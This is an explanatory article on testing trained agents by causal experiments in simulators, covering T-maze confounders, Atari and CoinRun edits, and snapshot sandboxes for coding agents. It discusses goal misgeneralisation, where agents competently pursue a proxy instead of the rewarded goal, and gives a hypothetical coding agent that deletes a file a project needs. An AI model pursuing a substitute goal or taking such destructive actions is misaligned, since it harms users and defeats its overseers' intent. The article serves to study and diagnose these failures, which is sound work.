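# Testing hypotheses about a trained agent with a simulator that can reset, rewind and branch

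## The agent, the simulator and its four controls

In machine learning, an agent is a trained system that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions. It may be a small network that moves a marker through a maze, or a language model that reads files and runs commands. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses, usually a probability distribution over the possible actions. Training produces the policy by adjusting thousands or billions of numbers. Nobody writes the rule out in words, so people have to find out after training what the agent responds to. If the agent acts inside a simulator, a program that computes its surroundings, they can do this by experiment. They can stop the program, take it back to an earlier moment, change one thing and let it run on. Delétang, Grau-Moya, Martic and colleagues (2021) developed this into a method in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI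 Safety*, a technical report from the AI laboratory DeepMind, and tried it on six questions that an analyst might ask about an agent. They argue that observation alone cannot answer any of the six.

One test case is a T-shaped maze. The agent starts at the foot, three steps along a corridor from the junction, and the end of each arm is two steps north or south of the junction. One arm holds a reward. The floor is either sand or grass, and the reward is always in the north arm on sand and in the south arm on grass. If the trained agent collects the reward every time, it may be heading for the reward, or it may have learned to go north on sand and south on grass regardless of where the reward is.

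The log of the agent's behaviour can't show whether it follows the reward or the floor. In every run, the agent turns north on sand or south on grass, and an agent of either kind would produce this log. The two explanations give the data the same probability, so another million runs of the same sort would favour neither. A grass maze with the reward at the north end would distinguish them, because an agent that follows the reward would turn north there, while one that follows the floor would still turn south.

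The problem comes from how Google DeepMind's *agent debugger*, the software that accompanies the report, generates its mazes. The code picks one of two kinds of world with equal probability, then uses that choice to set both the floor and the position of the reward. The kind of world is therefore a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables vary together although neither affects the other. A parameter controls how often the reward is on the usual side for that world. At 1.0, it always is. At 0.9, a tenth of the mazes would have the reward on the other side, and even a plain log of those runs would separate the two explanations by showing which cue the agent follows. When a log contains no such runs, it can't separate them, and an analyst who has only the finished log can't produce the missing runs.

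Language-model agents raise the same difficulty in a messier form. If a coding agent always edits the right file, but the bug report and the error message both identify that file, its successes don't show which of the two it uses. *DoVer* (2025), a paper on debugging groups of cooperating language-model agents, criticises the usual practice of having a model read the log of a failed task and blame a particular step. That diagnosis is only a hypothesis until an intervention tests it.

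### The loop and its equations

Delétang and colleagues describe the agent and its surroundings with four quantities at each step $t$. The world state $w_t$ covers everything that is the case in the surroundings: the walls, the floor, where the reward lies, where the agent stands. The observation $o_t$ is the part of this that reaches the agent. The memory $m_t$ is whatever the agent carries over from earlier steps, and $a_t$ is its action. With the indices arranged so that the agent takes in an observation before it acts, the loop is

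$$\begin{aligned} w_t &\sim P(W_t \mid w_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) && \text{(world state)} \\ o_t &\sim P(O_t \mid w_t) && \text{(observation)} \\ m_t &\sim P(M_t \mid m_{t-1}, o_t) && \text{(memory)} \\ a_t &\sim P(A_t \mid m_t) && \text{(action)} \end{aligned}$$

where the sign $\sim$ means "drawn at random from". The first two lines belong to the environment and the last two to the agent; the last line is the policy. For a coding agent, $w$ would be the file system and anything else its tools can touch, $o$ the output of the latest command, $m$ the conversation so far and $a$ the next command.

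Probabilities fix how often things happen over many runs. They leave open why one particular run went as it did, and for that the report rewrites the same loop as ordinary functions with a random input $\omega$:

$$\begin{aligned} w_t &= f_W(w_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \omega) \\ o_t &= f_O(w_t, \omega) \\ m_t &= f_M(m_{t-1}, o_t, \omega) \\ a_t &= f_A(m_t, \omega), \qquad \omega \sim P(\omega) \end{aligned}$$

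All the randomness in the system now comes from $\omega$, so $\omega$ and the starting state together determine the whole run. Computers already work this way, because a pseudo-random number generator turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random but is always the same for the same seed.

The world and memory make up the combined state $s_t = (w_t, m_t)$. (The report prints $\omega_t$ for $w_t$ here, evidently a typo.) A run is the sequence $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ with its observations and actions. To continue a run exactly, software needs both $s_t$ and the run's position in each sequence of random numbers. The world, memory and these positions make up the executable state, and a snapshot is a saved copy of it. In Google DeepMind's code, the agent's half of the snapshot holds its memory and seed. The network's trained weights are kept outside the snapshot and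 stay fixed, so every experiment tests the same policy.

### Four things to do to a run

The first control is the reset, which starts a run from a state the analyst chooses. The obvious use in the T-maze is to set up the grass maze with the reward to the north, a combination that never occurred in training, and see where the agent goes.

The next control, moving back and forward, lets the analyst return to any state $s_t$ in a recorded run and step forward from it. With the same random inputs, the original continuation should repeat, so this control doesn't answer a causal question on its own. Its use is to let two continuations start from the same state. This requires a complete snapshot of that state, and snapshots in real software are often incomplete.

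Then there is the seed. The analyst keeps everything up to $s_t$ and replaces $\omega$ with a fresh $\omega'$ from there on:

$$s_0, \dots, s_t, s_{t+1}, s_{t+2}, \dots \quad\text{becomes}\quad s_0, \dots, s_t, s'_{t+1}, s'_{t+2}, \dots$$

If the agent turns north under every new seed, chance had little to do with the turn, but if it turns north under only half of them, there is little of a decision to explain. The agent and environment can have separate seeds, so the analyst can vary the agent's randomness while keeping the environment's fixed. Even with the same seed, two runs can diverge once one of them draws more random numbers than the other.

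The published tool's two seed functions behave differently, which can mislead an analyst. The function for the agent's seed changes only the seed and leaves the run where it was. The function for the environment's seed also resets the environment, but the agent keeps its memory. An analyst who called it halfway through a run would get an agent with memory of one maze at the start of another, instead of continuing from the same point with different randomness.

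The fourth control starts a branch, a new continuation from a moment in an existing run, usually after altering something. (A reseeded continuation is also a branch, but only its random numbers change.) The debugger runs until it meets a condition set by the analyst, applies the change, and continues. The change can move an object, replace a piece of floor or force the agent's next few actions. After an edit to the maze, the code redraws the board so that $o_t$ agrees with the edited $w_t$ and the agent doesn't act on an outdated observation. When the analyst forces an action, the agent still processes its observation, updates its memory, uses up its random number and chooses an action. The debugger discards that choice and sends the forced action to the environment, which overrides only one of the four equations.

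### Seeing, setting, and asking what would have happened

Overriding one equation and leaving the others alone is the central operation of a whole theory of causation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Its basic object is the structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as a set of background variables $U$ that come from outside the model, a set of variables $V$ that the model accounts for, a probability distribution over $U$, and one function for each variable in $V$:

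$$v_i \leftarrow f_i(pa_i, u_i)$$

Here $pa_i$ stands for the values of the variable's direct causes, its "parents", and $u_i$ for its background variables. The arrow means that the right side produces the left, and not the reverse. The background variables are the exogenous noise, which in the agent's loop is $\omega$. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) compares structural equations with two other notations, causal graphs and potential outcomes. The potential outcomes framework assigns each individual one outcome under each possible treatment. Structural equations are the natural choice for an agent in a simulator, since the simulator already consists of them.

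An intervention, written $do(X = x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$. A dice game from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how this differs from observing $X = x$. Someone rolls two dice and reports only their sum $X$ and their difference $Y$. The difference is zero in one roll out of six. If we observe that the sum is two, the difference must be zero, because both dice show a one. If we instead change the reported sum to two, the dice don't change, and the chance of a zero difference is still one in six.

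For the maze, let $F$ be the floor, $R$ the position of the reward and $Y$ the arm that the agent enters. The kind of world determines $F$ and $R$. $Y$ depends on what the agent sees of $F$ and $R$, and on the agent's own noise. Let $\pi(f, r)$ be the probability that the agent goes north when the floor is $f$ and the reward is at $r$. We can then ask three kinds of question.

A question of association asks what one observation tells about another. Given that the floor is sand, how likely is the agent to go north? On sand the reward is always to the north, so

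$$P(Y = \text{north} \mid F = \text{sand}) = \pi(\text{sand}, \text{north}),$$

which is 1 for the reward-follower and 1 for the floor-follower.

A question of intervention asks what happens if we lay the floor ourselves. The reward then no longer goes with the floor and sits in either arm half the time:

$$P(Y = \text{north} \mid do(F = \text{sand})) = \tfrac12\,\pi(\text{sand}, \text{north}) + \tfrac12\,\pi(\text{sand}, \text{south}).$$

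For the floor-follower this is 1, and with grass in place of sand it is 0. For the reward-follower it is one half with either floor. The important result is the difference between the two floors, which is 1 for the floor-follower and 0 for the reward-follower. $\pi(\text{sand}, \text{south})$ is the term that can't be estimated from the log, because sand never occurred with a reward to the south.

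A counterfactual question is about one run that has already happened. For example, an agent on sand, with the reward to the north, went north. Would it have gone north in that same run if the floor had been grass? The note *3 layer causal hierarchy* writes such questions as $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, the probability that $Y$ would have been $y$ had $X$ been $x$, given that $X$ was in fact $x'$ and $Y$ was $y'$. It adds that answering them requires functional or structural equations, or known properties of such equations.

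Action probabilities alone don't determine what the agent would have done on a different floor at the same moment. Suppose the reward is to the north, and a less decisive agent goes north 90% of the time on sand and 70% of the time on grass. It draws a number $u$ between 0 and 1, and goes north on sand if $u < 0.9$ and on grass if $u < 0.7$. If we saw it go north on sand, $u$ was below 0.9, so the chance that it would also have gone north on grass is $0.7/0.9$, about 78%. A second program could use the same rule on sand but go north on grass if $u > 0.3$, which also happens 70% of the time. Then only values of $u$ between 0.3 and 0.9 give north on both floors, so the chance drops to $0.6/0.9$, about 67%. No experiment that draws fresh random numbers can tell these two programs apart. An analyst who saved $u$ doesn't need probabilities and can rerun the moment on grass with the same $u$.

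Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity is normal. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem states, roughly, that for almost all structural causal models, the answers at one level do not determine the answers at the next. Observations generally do not determine the effects of interventions, which in turn do not determine counterfactuals. Bareinboim and colleagues also note that someone who has the mechanisms themselves can simulate them to compute any causal answer. An analyst with a simulator is close to that position. The maze is available as source code, and although nobody can interpret the weights of the agent's function $f_A$, anyone with a copy can run it on any input they choose, which is all an intervention requires.

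In *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), a review on a Columbia University statistics blog, the reviewer remarks in passing that the *do* operator makes no sense to him as a general construct. The worry is understandable for a variable like body weight. Diet, surgery and illness all lower it, with different consequences for health, so "set weight to 70 kilos" doesn't name a definite act. A simulator removes much of this problem because setting a variable there means making a particular edit to a particular field. The problem returns when the variable is vague. "Make the email sound more urgent" could mean many different edits to a language-model agent's inbox, and testing one of them gives a result about that edit only.

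### From a hunch to a checked answer

In the workflow in Delétang and colleagues, the analyst first watches the trained agent in a few environments, experiments informally and forms a suspicion. The analyst then writes down a causal model, which mostly means deciding what to leave out. A full run of the maze records every position at every step, while the model above keeps three facts from it and adds the hidden kind of world. Next, the analyst runs the simulator to fill in the model's numbers, here the four values of $\pi$ for two floors and two reward positions. The analyst can then query the model, for instance by working out $P(Y \mid do(F))$ from the formula, and go back to the simulator to set the floor by hand and check whether the agent turns as often as the model predicts.

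Most causal research has to do without the last step, checking the calculated effect by experiment. An epidemiologist who calculates the effect of a diet from survey data can seldom impose the diet on people. Here the check takes a few seconds of computing, and it catches mistakes. For example, if the analyst had left out the arrow from reward to agent, the model would predict that moving the reward on a fixed floor changes nothing, and one experiment would show that prediction to be wrong.

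The check can only compare set-ups described by the variables the analyst picks, so it won't catch every mistake. For example, an agent that heads for any tile of the reward's colour would pass every test above as a reward-follower, until someone tested it with another tile painted that colour.

The method treats the agent as a black box. Experimenters change the agent's situation and observe what it does, without inspecting its weights or trying to interpret its internal activity. They can therefore use the same procedure on a small recurrent network and on a large language model. They do need more access than sending inputs and reading outputs, because to rewind the agent they must copy its memory and later restore it, even if they don't understand what the memory contains.

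The approach is much older than machine learning. Delétang and colleagues trace it to Wilhelm Cauer's work on electrical networks, the cybernetics of Norbert Wiener and Ross Ashby, and Ronald Fisher's theory of experiments. Ashby's standard example was an engineer who has to work out what a sealed box does by turning its dials and watching its needles. Google DeepMind (2022) later used the same kind of test to ask whether a system contains an agent at all. Its proposed criterion is that an agent adapts its behaviour when the effects of its actions change, which an experimenter can test by changing those effects.

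In his crop experiments, Fisher assigned treatments to plots at random because a field cannot grow the same season's wheat both with and without a fertiliser. Randomising made the two groups of plots alike on average. An analyst with a complete snapshot can run the same maze twice from the same moment with the same $\omega$, changing only the floor.

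## Resetting a run with one feature changed

A feature is easiest to change at the start of a run, because the software has no earlier events to restore. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the reward in the T-maze steers the agent. The simulator builds a maze from a seed and sets the agent's memory to the blank state in which every run begins. The analyst tosses a coin to choose which arm gets the reward, leaving the floor, walls, starting square and seeds unchanged. The simulator redraws the picture that the agent receives, the agent runs to the end of an arm, and the analyst records which one. The analyst then repeats the procedure with a new seed and a new toss.

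The coin is useful because nothing in the maze affects it. The kind of world still determines the floor, but the coin determines where the reward goes. Over many runs, the mazes with the reward on the left contain the same mixture of sand and grass as those with the reward on the right, and the same mixture of everything else that might sway the agent, including things the analyst has never thought of. If the agent still goes left more often when the reward is on the left, the reward's position is the reason. If the analyst instead chose by eye which mazes to edit, whatever guided the choice could bring the old correlation back.

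### Grass and sand

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* applies the method to two agents in the T-maze, whose arms it calls left and right. Agent A trained only in mazes with sand and the reward on the left, or grass and the reward on the right. Agent B trained in all four combinations. For the test, the experimenters started from the two combinations that agent A knew. They then decided at random whether to switch the reward to the other arm before the agent set off. In a separate test they randomised the floor instead. These are the estimated probabilities, based on 1,000 runs:

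| What the experimenters did | What the agent did | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched mazes with the reward on the left | Went left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Watched mazes with the reward on the right | Went right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Put the reward on the left | Went left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Put the reward on the right | Went right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Laid grass | Went left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
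| Laid sand | Went right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

The recurring 0.996 probably reflects a 100% success rate. The estimation method adds one imaginary run per outcome to every count. If 1,000 runs divide evenly over four combinations of floor and reward, each combination has 250 runs, and an agent that succeeds in all 250 gets an estimate of 251/252, or 0.996.

To see where the figure near one half comes from, write $F$ for the floor, $R$ for the reward's position and $Y$ for the arm the agent enters, as before. The probability of going left after the experimenters put the reward on the left splits into one term for each floor:

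$$P(Y = \text{left} \mid do(R = \text{left})) = \sum_f P(Y = \text{left} \mid F = f, do(R = \text{left}))\, P(F = f \mid do(R = \text{left})).$$

Two things simplify this. Moving the reward doesn't change the floor, so the last factor is just $P(F = f)$. And the agent responds to a given floor and reward position in the same way whether the experimenters or the maze generator placed the reward, so the *do* in the other factor can become an ordinary condition. The result is the adjustment formula:

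$$P(Y = \text{left} \mid do(R = \text{left})) = \sum_f P(Y = \text{left} \mid F = f, R = \text{left})\, P(F = f).$$

Plain observation uses the same sum but weights each term by $P(F = f \mid R = \text{left})$, the share of each floor among mazes with the reward on the left. According to the description of the training mazes, that share is 1 for sand and 0 for grass. The adjustment formula instead uses the share of each floor among all mazes, which is one half. For an agent that follows the floor, going left on sand and right on grass, the formula gives $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = \tfrac12$. For an agent that follows the reward, it gives $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 1$. Agent A's 0.536 and 0.473 are slightly above and below one half, and a sample in which 53% of the mazes had the floor that sends it left would account for both.

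Without the edits, nobody could have filled in the formula. It needs the agent's behaviour in these four cells, and a log of unedited runs covers two of them:

| | Reward on the left | Reward on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Sand | Agent goes left | No runs |
| Grass | No runs | Agent goes right |

The formula for $do(R = \text{left})$ needs both cells of the left-hand column, but the log has no runs on grass with the reward on the left. If $x$ is the unknown probability of going left in that case, we can conclude only that the answer is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 x$, which can be anything from one half to 1. The correct answer is one half for agent A and 1 for agent B. Software can hide this gap because the estimation method includes imaginary runs. In an empty cell they are the only runs, and they set $x$ to one half. An analyst who gave the program only the log would get about 0.75 for both agents,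 with no indication that the value of $x$ didn't come from data.

The floor labels in the published table appear to be swapped. An agent that learned to find the reward on the left on sand should go left when the experimenters lay sand, but the table has agent A going left on grass and right on sand. The mistake may instead be in the description of the training, because the same paper's next experiment, a memory test, uses grass as the sign for left, but agent A follows the floor in either case.

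The reward test shows that agent A mostly ignores the reward. Since the agent succeeds almost every time in unedited mazes, it must be using something correlated with the reward. Identifying what that was required the separate test with the floor. Delétang and colleagues remark that finding the confounder can be much harder than discovering that there is one.

### One average, four quadrants

An analyst may also want to know whether an agent copes with a whole class of situations. In one pick-up experiment, two agents were trained in a square room with a single reward. The reward could be anywhere in the room for agent A but was always in the southern quadrant for agent B. When the test also put every reward in the south, both agents did well, with success rates of 0.988 and 0.965. The experimenters then took starting positions from that test and moved the reward to places all over the room,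 with 1,000 runs per agent. Agent A's success rate stayed between 0.985 and 0.988 in every quadrant. Agent B's was 0.986 in the south, 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north.

A success rate over a class of situations is an average, weighted by how often each situation comes up in the test. If a test put nine in ten rewards in the south and spread the rest evenly over the other quadrants, agent B would score about 94%, and nobody would guess that it fails three times out of four in one part of the room. Dividing the class by quadrant and setting the quadrant by hand gives a separate success rate for each part, whatever its share of the test. The paper interprets agent B's results as a decline with distance from the south. That fits the north, but the success rates in the east and west differ by 0.2 even though both border the south, so something else must also affect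 them. The natural next step is to divide the room into smaller pieces.

Robotics researchers now do this on a large scale. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) alters one kind of feature at a time in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. The agents are vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to *DIVA* (2026), there are 10,030 altered tasks in seven categories, such as the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction and the lighting, and the agents train only on the unaltered tasks. The model in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeds in 96.75% of standard LIBERO runs and 80% of the altered ones. Its success rate is 94.92% with changed lighting, 65.67% with a moved camera and 60.77% with a different starting pose. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026)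 reports a more extreme case, in which a model ranks fourth of fourteen overall but succeeds in 9.8% of the tasks with a moved camera.

*RoboSeed* warns against a causal reading of the comparison between camera and lighting changes because the categories differ in difficulty and make-up. The sizes of a camera shift and a change in lighting also can't be measured in a common unit, so the comparison does not establish that these models depend more on the camera than on the lighting. Gentler camera shifts might have reversed the order. Comparing the altered and unaltered versions of the same task is safer, though *RoboSeed* ran each altered task only once.

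### Editing Atari games

The first experiments of this kind on larger agents used games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console whose games became the standard test for reinforcement learning. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote an editable version of one of them, Amidar. The player walks along a grid of 88 line segments, avoids enemies, and scores the first time it crosses each segment. When the experimenters marked one segment as already crossed before the game began, a trained agent's score fell to about a tenth of its usual value, although the level was slightly closer to completion. The agent mostly stood still in games with such edits.

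The edited games might simply have been harder, so Witty and colleagues trained new agents on each kind of edited game. An agent trained with some segments already crossed earned 77% of the normal score, so that game was playable and the original agent's failure there was due to the agent. An agent trained with some enemies missing earned only 14%, so the control didn't work for that edit, and a low score for the original agent would be hard to interpret.

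The same group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst later built *ToyBox* (2018), a set of rewritten Atari games with editable states. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) used it to check saliency maps, a popular way of explaining agents. A saliency map is a heat map laid over the screen that shows which regions most affect the network's output. They found that 11 papers relying on such maps made 46 claims about agents' behaviour but included further experiments for only 3 of them.

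In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and agents often dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks. The saliency map lights up around the tunnel, which led observers to the well-known claim that the agent aims for it. If the claim is right, the bright patch should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that the patch faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right, so its brightness depended on the tunnel's location as well as the tunnel itself.

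They also looked at the score display in Amidar, which was often as bright on the map as the player. They occasionally reset the displayed score to zero, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down. All four edits changed how much reward the agent earned, usually because it died early. So the agent used the display, even though it contains nothing a player needs. But the maps looked much the same under every edit, and how much an edit changed the map correlated only weakly with how much it changed the agent's play (0.04 to 0.27).

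Rewriting games by hand is slow, so Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, edited the original games instead. They had no source code, so they worked out which cells of the console's memory held which objects and overwrote those cells while the game ran. In Pong, a simple tennis game, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the paddle's height reveals the ball's height. One edit freezes the opponent from the moment it returns the ball until the agent hits it back. With this edit, the average score of agents trained on the original game with PPO, a common learning algorithm, fell from 16.0 to −12.6. Random play scores about −20. Agents trained on the edited game reached 18.1, so the game was still easy to win, and the original agents did worse because they had learned to watch the opponent.

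Two of the paper's other examples don't support that kind of conclusion. The PPO agents scored zero in Donkey Kong without the falling barrels and in Kangaroo without the enemies, while human players did far better than before. But agents trained on those edited games also scored zero. Those agents can't have failed because of a habit they learned in the original game, and they may not have learned to play at all, since their training runs were short (10 million frames).

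Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, expanded the collection to more than 224 variations and based their argument on those that make a game easier. If an agent does worse in a harder game, the cause could be the added difficulty or the agent's reliance on a shortcut. Added difficulty can't explain a drop in an easier game. To check that the edits made the games easier, they had about 130 people each practise the original version of one of 15 games and then play both versions. People did better on the simplified versions of 13 games and worse on two, slightly on Bank Heist and clearly on Ms. Pac-Man. Among agents that read raw pixels, the one that held up best, trained with an algorithm called IMPALA, still lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15. Agents that received a list of objects instead of pixels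 were little affected by changes of colour, but most changes to the rules of play still made them do much worse.

The comparison with human players is weaker evidence than it looks. People know what a parked car is before they play a game about crossing a road, but an agent that has only seen moving cars doesn't. If its score falls when the cars stop, that shows its play depends on the cars moving, but not that it was using their movement as a shortcut. The Pong edit, by contrast, removes a specific shortcut that we can identify.

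Memory edits also have a practical weakness because nobody can read what else a memory cell does. *JAXtari* (2026), a successor to HackAtari, rewrites Atari-style games in JAX, a library for fast numerical computing, so experimenters can change the rules in readable source code.

### Moving the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a jumping game in which the agent starts at the far left of a level and is rewarded only for touching a coin at the far right. The levels vary a great deal, but the coin is always at the end, so an agent that seeks the coin behaves the same as one that just goes right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agent jumped over obstacles as skilfully as before but ran past the coin to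 the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skill in a new setting but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

The number of coins an agent collects doesn't show whether it is pursuing them, because an agent that just runs right will often bump into the coin on the way. Langosco and colleagues therefore also measured how often an agent would hit a coin it couldn't see. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, found that a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference may come only from the trained agent being better at staying alive. Without the baseline, the 59% could be mistaken for evidence that the agent usually pursues the coin.

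Other tests in the same paper set two cues against each other. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it picked the gem 89% of the time. So colour mattered more to it than shape, which the training runs could not have shown.

A few exceptions in the training levels can change what an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The exceptions add runs with combinations of the two cues that would otherwise be missing, and these runs make it possible to separate the cues in training, just as they do in an analysis.

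*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a routine measurement to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. It evaluates agents on levels where the true goal and a suspected substitute require different behaviour, and scores the behaviour against both. An agent that scores low on the true goal but high on the substitute is competently pursuing the wrong goal, while one that scores low on both is incompetent.

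### How an edit can mislead

Some edits change more than the analyst intended. Atrey and colleagues call these fat-hand interventions, a term from causal modelling. Their example is teleporting the player to a new position, which also changes its distance from every enemy. Edits to text often have the same problem. If an analyst deletes a file name from a bug report to see whether a coding agent relies on it, the report also becomes shorter and perhaps ungrammatical. Comparing the full saved state before and after an edit will reveal unplanned changes to the simulated world. For the bug report, the better check is to delete an irrelevant phrase of the same length from the original. If the agent reacts to that as well, its reaction to the first edit doesn't show that it relies on the file name.

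An edit can also have no effect. Pong keeps the height of the opponent's paddle in two memory cells, and the game overwrites one of them at every step. An experimenter who edited that cell would see no change in the agent's behavior and might conclude that the agent ignores the opponent. The experimenter can catch this by advancing the game one step and reading the value again.

Off-support states, which the agent and its world would never reach by themselves, are harder to deal with and often impossible to avoid. For agent A, a grass maze with the reward on the left was such a state, and any edit that separates two features that have always gone together will create one. Witty and colleagues distinguish these from states that the agent doesn't visit but could have reached by other actions. Those are closer to its experience, and an experimenter can produce them without editing anything,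 for instance by forcing a few random moves. But they tend to differ from normal play in many ways at once, so the experimenter can't use them to isolate a cause.

An analyst may mistake an agent's confusion for a preference. An agent that gets an input unlike anything in its training may act arbitrarily, and such behaviour is weak evidence of how it normally chooses actions. The pattern of failure helps tell the two apart. Agent A went 99% of the time to the arm that its floor predicted, even when the reward was elsewhere, and only an agent that follows the floor would do that so regularly. The Amidar agent that stood still wasn't following any recognisable cue. Witty and colleagues also measured the distance between the network's internal activity in each edited state and its activity in training states, and scores were lowest where the distance was greatest. An analyst who sees the same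 relationship should suspect unfamiliarity before other explanations.

Leftover memory can spoil a reset. The agents in the T-maze have a recurrent memory, and if it survives from one run to the next, the agent enters the edited maze having already seen the original. An analyst who always ran the original first would then mistake the effect of that experience for an effect of the edit. Even agents with no recurrent memory can carry something over. Atari agents usually receive the last four frames together, so unless the software clears the old ones, the first decisions of a new run depend partly on the previous game. A coding agent may find notes that an earlier run left on the disk. The analyst can detect these problems by running the unedited start on its own and again after other runs, then checking that the agent's first action probabilities are identical. Atrey and colleagues warn that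 their method would work badly for repeated edits on recurrent agents, because the memory of earlier edits is part of the run.

Resetting a run with one feature changed can still miss a confounder that nobody thought to vary. Randomising the reward correctly shows the reward's effect whatever else is in the maze, but the experimenter has to guess which feature to test next. In the T-maze the floor is easy to spot because it covers most of the picture, but Delétang and colleagues admit that finding the confounder by eye won't work in general. In CoinRun, moving the coin exposed one confounder but left another. The level still ended in a wall, so the agent might have been going right or heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent carried on through it in all 114 runs that reached it.

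An analyst can detect a missing cause by checking how much of the agent's behaviour the known causes explain. When the analyst laid the floor at random, the floor predicted agent A's choice of arm about as well as the complete record of its unedited runs did, which leaves little for any other feature to explain. If the floor had predicted the choice only 80% of the time, the analyst would have had to keep looking for other causes.

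## Restoring a run to an earlier moment

Resetting a run lets an analyst see what the agent does in a changed maze, but many questions concern events partway through a run. Suppose a coding agent reads a bug report, searches the code, runs the tests and, with its twelfth command, deletes a file the project needs. To find out what led to the deletion, the analyst has to restore the files, the conversation and everything else to their state just before that command. The analyst can either save a snapshot after every command and load the one from after the eleventh, or use prefix re-execution, which restarts the task and repeats the first eleven recorded commands.

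### Loading a copy or repeating the steps

Prefix re-execution works with any simulator that has a reset, because it needs only the starting state and the list of actions. The program sends the recorded actions to the simulator in order, without letting the agent choose again. This restores the simulator's state, but the agent's memory has to be restored separately. For a language-model agent, the analyst can copy the recorded messages back into the conversation. A recurrent network has to process the recorded observations again in order until its memory reaches the same point.

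Restoring a run by repeating its earlier actions takes longer when there are more steps to repeat. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay for coding agents that search for a repair by trying a step, backing up and trying another. Returning to an earlier moment took 14.2 seconds on average. Repeating earlier actions took about half of that time, and restarting the agent's program and reloading its indexes of the code took most of the rest. Copying the files back took only 4%.

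Repeating the same commands doesn't guarantee the same result. If the third command failed the first time because a server was slow, and now succeeds, all the later commands act on a different state. The analyst can catch this by comparing every new observation with the recorded one. In a 2026 study of how agents cope when software shortens their message history, Min and colleagues used prefix re-execution to rebuild 590 moments in simulated phone-app tasks. They checked each one with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the task, the step number and the list of commands. This check is weaker than comparing observations, but it is easy to mistake for a test of whether the state was restored. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that two re-executions with the same commands have the same fingerprint even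 if they end in different states. Nobody has measured whether the 590 rebuilt states matched the originals.

A snapshot avoids the repetition, but someone has to decide what to copy. A snapshot of the T-maze is a handful of numbers, but one for a coding agent includes much of a computer, and many agent frameworks copy only part of it. The files and the memory of running programs must be restored to the same moment. Dong and colleagues give the example of systems that restore the code with Git, a program for tracking versions of files. Any program still running in the sandbox (the isolated computer where the agent works) then has file contents in its memory that no longer exist on disk. If the software instead restores only the running program, that program works on files that have changed since the snapshot.

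DeltaBox is a sandbox that saves the files and the process memory together. On average, only about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the file data change between one command and the next, so it stores just the changes. It keeps the files in a stack of layers and allows writing only to the top one. To take a snapshot, it freezes that layer and puts an empty one above it. To go back, it switches to an older stack. It saves the memory with a fork, an operating-system function that duplicates a running process, and keeps the duplicate frozen until someone wants to return to that moment. A fork takes little time and extra memory because the two processes share their memory until one of them changes it.

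With this design, DeltaBox restored an earlier state in 1.86 milliseconds on average. E2B and CubeSandbox, two sandboxes that copy a whole virtual machine, took 425 and 644 milliseconds. DeltaBox took about 11 milliseconds to save a state, but it saves while the agent waits for its language model, so the agent loses no time. Restoring a state for each of a thousand branches would take about four hours at 14.2 seconds per restore and about two seconds with DeltaBox, although running the model for a thousand continuations could easily take longer than either.

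The two methods can also be combined. Many of a coding agent's commands only read files, so repeating them is harmless. DeltaBox has an optional setting that skips the full snapshot after such a command. To return to that point, it loads the last full snapshot and repeats the read-only commands that came after it. In one example, this applied to 77% of the snapshots.

Dong and colleagues ran 61 correctness checks on their file system, and it passed them all. They report how quickly it restores a run, but not how often a restored run continues as the original did.

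### What the copy has to contain

In real software, the executable state also includes clocks, caches and open connections. Each omission produces its own kind of error:

| Part of the state | What happens if the snapshot leaves it out |
|---|---|
| The world: files, databases, positions of objects | The agent finds the results of later steps, such as a file it hasn't written yet |
| The agent's memory or message history | The agent acts on events that haven't happened yet, or repeats work it has already done |
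| The position in each random number stream | Chance events come out differently, so a tool that failed in the original run now works |
| Clocks | Logins expire, time limits run out early and new files carry later dates |
| Caches, the copies that programs keep for speed | A program goes on using its old copy, and the restore has no effect |
| Open connections and running programs | Commands hang or fail because the program at the other end has moved on |

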